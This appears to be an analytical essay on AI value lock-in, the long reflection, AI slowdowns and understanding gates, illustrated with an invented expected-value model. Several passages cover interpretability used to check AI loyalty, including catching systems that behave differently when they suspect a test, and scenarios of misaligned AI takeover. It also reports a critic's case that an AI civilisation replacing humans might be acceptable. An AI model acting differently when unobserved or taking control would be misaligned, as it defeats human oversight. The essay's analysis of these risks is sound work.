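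Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that ordinary life produces irreversible change all the time. Over a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo, as when a country builds its towns around cars. Preventing such changes during a long reflection lasting centuries would take something like a world government. He also argues that people would get used to a static society and might come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, so the reflection might never end.

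In that case, the reflection itself would be the lock-in. One reply is that a long reflection needs to forbid only changes that nobody could ever reverse, such as extinction or giving permanent power to an AI, and could leave people free to rebuild their towns. Hanson answers that what matters is how hard a change is to reverse, since almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. He is right that there is no sharp line, but banning a few extreme actions, such as launching an AI that nobody could switch off, would require much less control than banning every change that is hard to reverse.

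The order of the phases is also a problem. The encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* credits Hanson, and Stocker in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, with the objection that becoming safe may already require decisions that people were supposed to leave until the reflection. For example, ending the threat of nuclear war for good might take a world government, but people would want to reflect before deciding whether to have one. A gate on AI has a smaller version of this problem, because somebody has to design the institution that enforces it before anyone has done the extra thinking.

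### Would people who reflected agree?

Even if people got the time and used it, they might reach different conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would converge on the correct moral view and want to act on it, even under good conditions.

People with different moral views currently agree on a lot, such as the value of health and of ending poverty. But health is useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement may not survive once technology can provide nearly everything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might then want to fill the universe with minds in simple, constant bliss. Someone who thinks people should get what they want might see that as a waste, since such minds might want almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together are still close after ten metres, but after 100 miles they could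 be far apart.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and Forethought finds a difficulty either way. If there are such facts, the correct view might seem so strange that most people wouldn't want to follow it. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

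Many people may also not want to act on the values they would reach through reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, this person might decide that their partner's happiness deserved no more weight than a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. Getting richer might not make people more altruistic either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that return.

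The same two philosophers are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant society for humans, while a small minority wants as many happy minds as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Or if protecting digital minds were cheap and most people didn't much care either way, the few who cared could pay for it. MacAskill had estimated that, if we survive, the future will be less than 1% as good as it could be. After considering such arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

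If people with different values can compromise, a delay might not need to change most people's values. It might be enough for a small movement on behalf of digital minds to form and gain some votes or property to bargain with. But this works only if power remains widely spread. If ten people control the future, probably none of them belongs to a movement that one person in a thousand supports. Threats could also ruin the compromise.

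This pessimism about agreement is strongest for someone who wants a near-best future. Someone focused on preventing suffering needs less agreement. People could ban the torture of digital minds without agreeing on the ideal life, though they would need to agree that those minds could suffer. That is partly a scientific question, and research can make progress on it during a delay.

### Evolved values as a starting point

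Reflection has to start from the values people already have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped those values in a way that undermines them. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. We seem to be in the same position if evolution gave us a moral belief because the belief helped our ancestors have children, and would have given it to us whether or not it was true.

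Some of these arguments challenge all of morality. If they succeed, reflection has no reliable starting point, and another thousand years of it might only make our mistakes more consistent. Narrower arguments could still be useful. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that our habit of favouring our own species comes from tribal instincts and is therefore unjustified. Dale and Saad suggest that a bias against digital minds might have a similar explanation, since our ancestors had no digital minds to cooperate with. If so, leaving digital minds out when deciding what AI should value would be hard to defend.

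They don't claim that these arguments succeed, and philosophers disagree strongly about them. One reply is that moral truths depend on our attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do, so evolution couldn't have led us away from them. But even on this view, our values could be mistaken. In one version, the moral truth is whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, and they might then drop some of the values evolution gave them.

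Dale and Saad also warn that an AI could take such arguments too far. A system that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species because of its tribal origins might also reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They therefore want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little, provided people can correct them later. This caution is sensible when the alternative is a catastrophe, but it favours existing values, and the machine of 1800 would have needed to change its values a lot.

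### Training AI to follow moral change

One way to keep an AI from freezing the values of its time is to train it on how values change. Qiu and colleagues built *ProgressGym* to test this. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of their centuries. They used 5,104 questions to score each model on 19 scales of values and outlook.

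A second AI then moves through the centuries, learning from the stand-ins, and faces three tasks:

- In *Follow*, it has to match the values of each century as it arrives.
- In *Predict*, it sees the same information but scores better for matching the values of later centuries.
- In *Coevolve*, its answers also help to train the human stand-ins, which imitates the feedback loop between people and chatbots. It scores well if the stand-ins move towards the values of later centuries.

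The researchers compared a "lifelong" method, which retrains the AI on each century's preferences, with an "extrapolative" method, which projects the trend forwards and trains the AI on the forecast. Roughly speaking, if support for an answer rose from 40% in one century to 50% in the next, a straight-line forecast would train the AI as if support were already 60%. A second-order forecast also allows for the trend speeding up or slowing down.

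The table gives results for versions trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

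The lifelong method did best at *Predict*, even though the forecasting methods seemed designed for that task. The second-order forecast did best at *Coevolve*, the task closest to the worry about lock-in. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common training method, the second-order forecast did best at both *Follow* and *Predict*. But in *Coevolve*, the forecasting methods damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions, and the researchers couldn't score it. They describe all these results as exploratory, and it would be unwise to choose a method based on them.

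The models are also weak stand-ins for historical values. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any text from the 13th century, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. More than 99.9% of the documents are in English, so the trend mostly reflects the English-speaking world.

A deeper problem is that *Predict* and *Coevolve* treat later values as the target. The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but a system that does well on these tasks learns what people will come to believe, whether or not it is an improvement. An AI in 1900 that predicted how comfortable people would become with factory farming would have been right, but if it had acted on that prediction, factory farming might have arrived sooner. Still, an AI that expects values to change is probably less dangerous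 than one that treats today's values as final, and the framework at least lets researchers measure the difference.

### Could AI make a short delay long enough?

AI might also help people reflect faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. It could correct factual mistakes and point out contradictions, and each person could have it simulate what they would think after millions of years of reflection. If so, a one-year delay might allow more moral thinking than has taken place in all of history.

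But thinking is only part of moral change. Suppose a reform takes 50 years, with 10 spent working out the arguments and 40 spent persuading people and changing institutions. If AI did the first part 100 times faster, the reform would still take just over 40 years. The history of slavery and farming suggests that the second part is the slower one, since good arguments existed long before most people acted on them. AI could also speed up persuasion, but it could do so as easily for bad values as for good ones.

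People would also choose their own advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out a policy, not whether their values are wrong. Owners of AI systems could do the same. Even an honest adviser might not be understood. A conclusion that took a superintelligence a million years of thought might make no more sense to us than online privacy would to a Sumerian priest.

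It would be hard to know whether to trust such an adviser. People can check an AI's proof of a theorem, but there is no agreed way to check a moral conclusion that nearly everyone finds repugnant. Such a conclusion might be a discovery, like the wrongness of slavery, or a clever-sounding mistake. Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In a small trial, three copies of a model might play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that our belief in the badness of early death is an evolutionary accident. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly bigger budget, and a single vote against would block the killing.

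The parliament does nothing when its members disagree, which makes it a good safeguard against sudden bad ideas but less useful for correcting a flaw that is already part of normal life. In 1800, one defender of common sense could have blocked the abolition of slavery. A better use for such a group might be to publish its disagreements, so that people could see which of their values a reasonable critic would question.

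If good moral advice can come only from more capable AI, slowing development would also delay that advice. This is the best argument that faster development could be safer for values. The time that matters is then between the arrival of a useful adviser and the point at which values become permanent. Suppose the adviser would arrive in 2030 and lock-in would follow in 2032. A two-year pause before 2030 would delay both and still leave two years for reflection, while a two-year pause after the adviser arrives would leave four. Amodei had similar doubts about a pause in 2023.

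An early pause could still help if people used it for work that doesn't require a better AI, such as building a movement or passing laws to protect digital minds. It could also give researchers time to find out whether an AI adviser merely repeats the opinions in its training text. In 1800, the engineers would probably have trained their adviser on the same books as their machine, so it might have repeated the same opinions.

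## Could better understanding or a slowdown make lock-in more likely?

A tool for checking an AI's values also lets people make sure those values never change. The institutions that enforce a slowdown could also become permanent, or help the wrong people get ahead.

### How interpretability would help a regime last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems would need to know that those systems were still loyal. Tests of behaviour can't settle this, so they suggest several uses for interpretability:

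- Supervisors could find out why a system had passed a test. If it had been trying to work out whether the situation was real, it might have been planning to act differently when it was.
- Supervisors could edit a system's beliefs so that it was certain nobody was testing it, then see what it did.
- They could watch for thoughts that showed doubt about the institution's founding principles.
- They could detect a large change in a system's goals without reading the argument that had caused it, so that the argument couldn't change the supervisors' goals too.

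Safety researchers would be glad to have all of these abilities now, but a tool that detects doubt would also be ideal for suppressing dissent. The supervisors of the machine of 1800 could reset it at the first sign of doubt about slavery, before it had finished the thought, so they would never learn its reasons.

Interpretability may not need to be complete to do this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that one central AI could interpret the institution's values, while supervisors would check only that every other system intended to obey it. Checking for a single motive should be easier than understanding a system's whole moral outlook. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually make its AI highly transparent if it chose its systems partly for transparency and spent heavily on studying them. The AuditBench results showed that today's tools are far from good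 enough.

An understanding gate could also put in place some of what lock-in requires. To run one, governments would need staff, laws and technical access for vetting AI systems continuously. The three authors point out that once a society has this sort of vetting and central enforcement, it might need few extra resources to make its arrangements last many times longer.

### A treaty that two rivals could trust

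In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes an AI-enforced treaty between two countries. Such a treaty could go badly wrong. Suppose two states have AI-run armies, and each fears the other will attack.

1. They agree to divide up space, to ban weapons suited to a surprise attack, and never to interfere with what the other does on its own territory or with its own computers. Nobody at the talks represents animals or digital minds, so the treaty doesn't mention them.
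2. Each state trains its military and police AI to obey the treaty and to stop anyone from building AI that doesn't.
3. Engineers from each state inspect the other's systems. Either government could have trained its army to attack in 20 years' time, so the engineers use interpretability to look for hidden loyalties.
4. They find none, and both governments put the systems in charge of enforcement.

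The inspections are accurate. Every system values the treaty exactly as both governments intended, and both governments are indifferent to digital minds, so the inspectors have no mismatch to report.

Fifty years later, researchers show that the digital workers in both states are in constant pain. Voters in one state free theirs but can do nothing for the workers in the other, because the treaty counts even economic pressure as interference, and their own army would enforce it against them. Britain hastened the end of slavery in other countries by putting pressure on them, which this treaty forbids.

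The two states needed interpretability for the third step. A government might trust its own army because it had trained it, but its rival would want to inspect the AI running that army. MacAskill says that future advances in interpretability would make such treaties possible "in principle at least". He also thinks that both sides would often want them, to avoid the waste of war, and that they needn't be permanent. A 30-year treaty would protect the two states from an attack next year as well as a permanent one would, and it would have expired before the researchers made their discovery. The digital workers might have been no better off without a treaty, since AI-run armies at war could have treated them as targets or hostages.

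### What might happen without better understanding

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned systems to end up in control if researchers don't learn how to understand and align AI. The choice may therefore be between two kinds of lock-in, with an open future less likely than it seems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without better understanding there is a 40% chance that misaligned AI takes over, a 20% chance that people lock in their own values, and a 40% chance that the future stays open. Suppose also that better understanding changes these chances to 10%, 35% and 55%. Lock-in by people becomes more likely, but so does an open future, because misaligned AI is much less likely to take over. Under more pessimistic assumptions, for example that nearly everyone who could lock in their values would do so, better understanding could make an open future less likely.

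Holding back research on interpretability would also be a poor way to stop a would-be dictator. If he had no serious rivals, he could take decades to study his own systems. Companies in a race need working tools soon, so the missing research would hurt them most. This argument doesn't apply to the treaty, though, because two rivals would need the tools before they could trust each other.

Alignment may not need interpretability. If ordinary training made AI reliably loyal, interpretability would add little safety, and its main use might be to reassure rival governments and nervous rulers. But nobody can currently show that training has worked, so this possibility is a weak reason to forgo the research.

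### Using the same tools to keep values open

Interpretability could also help people build an institution that changes only in ways they endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, a government whose AI could defeat any coup could still be voted out, provided its AI complied with the result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability of this kind may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values.

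The two states could instead have written a treaty that permanently banned surprise attacks but let voters in both countries amend everything else every ten years. Inspectors would then use the same tools as before to look inside the AI systems for a different motive, a willingness to accept any amendment, including one that took away the systems' own powers.

But somebody has to decide which sources of change to endorse. If the machine of 1800 had been built to obey Parliament, it would have accepted the 1833 vote to abolish slavery. Parliament was partly responding to outside pressure, though, including a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica that began in December 1831. A machine that allowed change only through votes might have prevented the revolt, leaving Parliament with one less reason to act. Animals and digital minds are in a worse position than people who can revolt, so a revisable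 treaty should at least appoint someone to speak for them.

The two states could also restrict what the inspectors look for. Inspectors might search for plans to use violence or ignore a vote, but not for moral doubts, so that an AI that came to think the treaty was unjust could say so. This would be a rule about how people use the tool, and a later government could drop the rule without inventing anything.

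### Enforcement that outlives its purpose

A worldwide slowdown would need somebody to enforce it. In the most detailed plan, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those using more than 10²². Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the most advanced research.

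These powers would tend to grow. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. To keep the same control over what people could build, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to monitor home computers, so they would restrict research on algorithms instead, which would also give the enforcers more power.

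*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, warns about the global government that a worldwide moratorium would need. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their plan, but they think the present course is much more dangerous. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good reply if the company would otherwise succeed, but it doesn't show that a council run by two governments would be safe. To guard against abuse, they would have several countries share control, define the enforcers' authority narrowly, and make the enforcers' work transparent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of open research questions, mentions that the most intrusive checks, such as sending in inspectors, could wait until a first monitor had raised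 an alarm, which could help keep that authority narrow.

It is also unclear when the enforcement would stop. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until there was a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods worked. They add that leaders might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. A government that liked the restrictions could always say that one of these problems remained unsolved.

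Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some actors may work to keep the limits after it becomes safe to lift them. He recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the states couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Hanson feared that a few people could veto ending the long reflection, whereas Finke's plan would let a few veto continuing the agreement. That makes a permanent bureaucracy less likely, but it also makes the limits more likely to lapse before anyone understands the models.

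One condition Finke considers is very close to an understanding gate. It would require developers to produce a capable model whose outputs researchers could explain with a complete set of intelligible features. He rates conditions of this general type high for tracking the real risk, but only medium for how easily people could verify that a developer had met them. He rates a fixed time limit low for tracking the risk and high for ease of verification. So the type of condition that better tracks the risk also leaves more room for argument about whether it has been met.

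### Protection for the companies already ahead

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that it would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. If an audit cost $20 million, a company with $60 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%.

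The leading companies might also profit from the slowdown itself. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that most business customers don't use the newest models. A company could save billions on training and keep selling its existing models, while new rules hit the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models that were undercutting it. The timing also invites suspicion, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

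Companies can have selfish reasons to support a slowdown that everyone needs, so their self-interest doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea. But companies that profit from a slowdown have a reason to prolong it. If only two or three companies survived, most of the world's AI systems would also take their values from two or three constitutions, and any blind spot in those constitutions would appear almost everywhere.

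The best reply is that a rule can exempt small developers. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, a training run below 10²² calculations would need no approval. That would answer much of Sacks's complaint, which is about small custom models. Such a rule would also stop the leaders first and give others time to catch up. The exemption has a drawback, though, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as Ya Libnan mentions.

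Who does the checking also matters. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, tells PYMNTS he would like the AI industry to sponsor and run its own oversight body, as American brokers do. That would let the companies already ahead judge their challengers. Those companies would find it harder to capture publicly funded auditors who answered to more than one government.

### An advantage for whoever doesn't slow down

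Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Common Dreams quotes him. If the more careful countries and companies are the only ones to slow down, less careful ones may choose the values that last. Mayank Kejriwal, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told PYMNTS that slowing a few leading companies "will not stop progress globally".

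Scher and colleagues, who want a very long halt, largely agree about slowing alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't try to stop anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Neither arrangement would allow enough time if understanding the models took five years.

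Their answer is verification. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make the chips or the equipment to produce them. A coalition could therefore track new chips, find existing ones, and use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. In case this fails, Finke would let any state withdraw on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took roughly that long, so members could respond before an outsider overtook them. An exit would also let any member restart the race, and he would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

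The rivalry argument assumes that a reckless government would control the AI it built. If interpretability is necessary for reliable loyalty, a dictator who skipped it to win the race might end up with a misaligned AI that locked in its own values instead of a lasting regime. That outcome would still be bad for the countries that had slowed down, but the risk of it gives the dictator a selfish reason to slow down too, if someone can convince him that the risk is real.

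### A sudden jump when the limits end

Some proposals limit how much computing power a company may use to train one model. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel, since engineers can still build a more efficient engine. Algorithms would keep improving under the limit, and people would see the effects gradually. But companies could also keep buying chips to run existing models, then use them all for training on the day the limit ended.

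*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. If the supply of chips grew that fast during a five-year limit, the largest possible training run would suddenly become 4.5⁵, or about 1,800, times bigger when the limit ended. The supply would probably grow more slowly if nobody could train large models, so this is a high estimate. Finke also points out that developers who expected a limit to end on a known date could prepare in advance.

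A jump like this could leave people with very little time for lasting decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made in 24 hours would have been much riskier. Governments that had to settle the legal status of billions of new digital minds at that speed would probably fall back on existing law, which treats software as property.

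The remedy is to raise the limit in steps, as Finke recommends. An 1,800-fold increase is about 11 doublings, so a limit that doubled every six months would spread it over five and a half years. An understanding gate is already somewhat gradual, because each pass allows a developer to build only the next model. The danger would return if the standard were so high that nobody could pass, and voters eventually lost patience and abolished the gate.

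### Who does the slowing

These risks depend heavily on who imposes the slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest recent case of a company acting alone. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Amodei promised to extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress on security by January. Nobody outside the company is required or able to enforce such a promise.

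A government can require every company in its territory to slow down, but it could exempt its own military. That would give it the exclusive access to advanced AI that makes a coup easier. According to Ya Libnan, the leading companies' calls for limits had produced no new American laws by early December 2026, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements and assume that each slowdown is large enough to matter.

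| Risk | One company slows down alone | One government slows its companies | Many states agree to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement outlives its purpose | Low: the company can restart when it likes | Medium: a later government can repeal the law | High, unless the agreement ends by default |
| Leading companies or states gain protection | Low: the company gives up ground | High, unless small developers are exempt | High: the United States and China would probably write the rules |
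| Others pull ahead | High: any rival can | Low at home, high abroad | Low if verification works and nearly everyone joins |
| Capabilities jump when limits end | Low: the delay is short and others continue | Medium: progress abroad continues | High after a long halt, lower if limits rise in steps |

An agreement among many states deals best with rivals but is the most likely to become permanent. A slowdown by one company tends to do less about rivals but is less likely to become permanent. This makes it hard to count on one kind of slowdown turning into another. In replies to its critics, *AI pause will likely backfire* discusses whether a stop-gap pause that never led to a global one would be worse than no pause at all. It could be worse if the lead is only a few months.

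### What past controls suggest

The fear of rivals has the most historical support. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three are widely believed to have them. North Korea signed, then announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated the ban on biological weapons. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired. These cases, all discussed by Finke, suggest that agreements between great powers break down more easily than they become permanent.

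There is some evidence that controls can last too long or protect those already ahead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It still recognises only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty is an example of a temporary control becoming permanent, though not clearly a harmful one, since most people are probably glad it survived. None of the treaties Finke surveyed gave specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

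An expiry date may not be enough to keep an emergency measure temporary. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979. Under American law, such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents were still renewing this one more than 40 years later. By contrast, biologists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules about two years later. They were a small group with little money at stake, which is no longer true of AI developers.

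The sudden jump has at least one rough precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. While the treaty was still in force, Japan began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice that size, and it started construction in 1937, the year after the treaty ended. The size of any jump in AI is conjecture, since nobody has capped the computing used for training and then removed the cap.

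Nobody has used interpretability to verify a treaty either, so the case of the two states is entirely conjecture. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but they have never had to check a weapon's goals. If inspectors could check the goals of AI systems, the history of broken treaties would be a poor guide to whether new ones would last. Japan, for example, could leave the naval treaty because its sailors obeyed Tokyo, but it could not have left if its fleet had been built to obey the treaty.

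## Is slower, gated development better on both views?

A gate could make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely but make it more likely that humans lock in bad values. People who most fear extinction might then favor the gate, while people who most fear suffering might oppose it. A small model with invented numbers shows when the two camps would agree.

The model has four outcomes:

- A is an open future. People survive, nobody has permanent control, and society can still find and correct its moral mistakes.
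- B is an indifferent civilisation. People thrive, but they have locked in values that give no weight to animals or digital minds.
- C is an AI civilisation. Misaligned systems have taken over and run everything for purposes of their own.
- D is no civilisation. For example, somebody uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, and nothing takes humanity's place.

It compares fast development with two kinds of gate. Under a broad gate, people use the delay to improve both AI alignment and their own values. Under a narrow gate, they improve only alignment.

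| Outcome | Extinction-focused value | Suffering-focused value | Chance under fast development | Chance under a broad gate | Chance under a narrow gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open future | 100 | –5 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| B, indifferent civilisation | 40 | –60 | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| C, AI civilisation | 5 | –30 | 30% | 18% | 13% |
| D, no civilisation | 0 | 0 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Extinction-focused score | | | 37.5 | 54.9 | 44.65 |
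| Suffering-focused score | | | –34 | –28.4 | –40.9 |

Each score is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For fast development on the extinction-focused view, that is 0.20 × 100 + 0.40 × 40 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.10 × 0 = 37.5. Zero means an empty universe on both scales, but a point on one scale isn't worth the same as a point on the other, so adding the two scores makes no sense.

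The broad gate is better than fast development on both views. The narrow gate is better on the extinction-focused view and worse on the suffering-focused one. It prevents many misaligned takeovers, but the people who stay in control can pass it with their old values, as the engineers of 1800 could have. All the probability it removes from misaligned takeover therefore goes to the indifferent civilisation.

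### Where the two views part

Compared with fast development, the narrow gate adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an indifferent civilisation. It takes 17 of them from the AI civilisation and 3 from no civilisation, and leaves the open future alone. Let *b* be how bad the indifferent civilisation is on the suffering-focused view, and *c* how bad the AI civilisation is. The gate then adds 0.20*b* of expected suffering and removes 0.17*c*. It makes things worse when

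0.20*b* > 0.17*c*, or *b* > 0.85*c*.

With *c* at 30, the gate does harm if *b* is above 25.5, and *b* is 60 in the model. The 0.85 is the share of the moved probability that came from the AI civilisation (17 of 20 points). The other 3 points came from a universe in which nobody would have suffered, so the narrow gate is slightly worse on this view even if the two civilisations contain equal amounts of suffering.

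The next table changes one value at a time and keeps all the probabilities the same.

| Changed value | View | Fast | Broad gate | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI civilisation is worth 60, not 5 | Extinction-focused | 54 | 64.8 | 51.8 |
| No civilisation is worth 45, not 0 | Extinction-focused | 42 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Indifferent civilisation is –20, not –60 | Suffering-focused | –18 | –14.4 | –16.9 |
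| AI civilisation is –90, not –30 | Suffering-focused | –52 | –39.2 | –48.7 |
| AI civilisation is –42, not –30 | Suffering-focused | –37.6 | –30.6 | –42.5 |
| No civilisation is –31, not 0 | Suffering-focused | –37.1 | –30.6 | –43.1 |
| Open future is –40, not –5 | Suffering-focused | –41 | –42.4 | –47.9 |

The result for the narrow gate is easily reversed, whereas the broad gate loses only in the last row. On the suffering-focused view, the broad gate loses when the open future is worse than –33. Someone who expects even well-meaning people to spread wild animals and sentient simulations through space might rate the open future that low.

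The model also favors the broad gate because its numbers are based on the assumption that people use the extra time to improve their values. If they don't, a gate intended to be broad is actually narrow.

### Is an AI civilisation worth so little?

The model scores an AI civilisation at 5 out of 100 on the extinction-focused view. A utilitarian critic of delay, writing for other effective altruists, argues that people rarely justify scores this low. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a future, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, whose members might have lives worth living. The usual case for delay treats the two alike. Utilitarians are supposed to count welfare wherever it occurs, so the critic concludes that the usual case depends on a preference for the human species.

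The critic agrees that it would be terrible for the people killed, but compares the longer-run loss to what happens when each generation dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values. One reply is that children share most of their parents' values, through genes and upbringing, while a misaligned AI might share almost none. The critic answers that AI systems learn from human writing, so their values won't be arbitrary. That seems partly right but not entirely reassuring, since today's models have also learned our attitudes to farm animals.

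Another reply is that AI systems may not feel anything. The critic thinks this uncertainty could favour either side, since AI might also produce more value than humans would, and that we should therefore suspend judgement. In the model, that would mean giving an AI civilisation a middling score. The two human-controlled outcomes under fast development have an average value of 60. If there were a 50% chance that AI systems felt nothing, and their civilisation were otherwise as good as that average, it would be worth 30. The narrow gate would still score higher than fast development, by 47.9 to 45.

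If an AI civilisation is worth more than about 47, the narrow gate loses on the extinction-focused view too. The broad gate loses only if an AI civilisation is worth more than 150, half as much again as the open future. The critic's argument is therefore a serious objection to a gate that only keeps humans in charge, but a weak one to a gate that makes whoever is in charge behave better. A commenter replied along similar lines that even someone who didn't mind AI systems inheriting the world could want to avoid creating them during a race, and to have time to study which traits make them cooperative. The critic doubts that people would use the time this way, and thinks that aligning AI with human interests could entrench human biases.

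The critic also says that people would die because of a delay. About 68 million people will die each year over the next decade. If advanced AI could have saved them all, a ten-year pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive. If the pause only cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, people alive today would lose more than they gained.

On this arithmetic, a delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it reduces the risk by at least 0.83 percentage points per year. In the model, the broad gate cuts the combined chance of an AI civilisation or no civilisation from 40% to 25%, and the narrow gate cuts it to 20%. If everyone dies in those outcomes, these reductions would justify delays of up to 18 years for the broad gate and 24 for the narrow one. But the model starts from a much higher risk than 2%, and a reader who thinks 2% is right has reason to take the lives lost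 to a delay seriously. The calculation also makes the very optimistic assumption that AI would have started preventing every death on the first day of the pause.

The critic argues that people care less about the species than they think, and offers a choice between two futures to show it. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and aliens inherit the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. Most people would presumably choose the first. But the second is so miserable that this preference is weak evidence of how much people would give up for humanity's survival in a more ordinary case.

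### Would somebody else replace us?

The model also assumes that the universe stays empty if humans die out. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill doubts this. He thinks that if most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Taking both chances as 50% leaves a 25% chance that no other civilisation replaces ours. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than the model implies, provided the replacement was as good as our civilisation would have been.

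In the model, this raises the extinction-focused value of "no civilisation" from 0 to 45 (75% of the average of 60) and lowers its suffering-focused value to about –31. As the second table shows, the order of the three policies stays the same on both views. The gates move only 3 points of probability away from extinction, so what happens after extinction doesn't matter very much here, though it would matter far more when judging a plan to prevent pandemics.

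MacAskill also points out that an AI takeover is bad for the long-term future only if an AI civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. He suspects most readers will think it would be worse. But anyone who thinks this can't also say that predicting which human-controlled futures would be better is hopeless, so they have to take seriously the difference between the open future and the indifferent civilisation.

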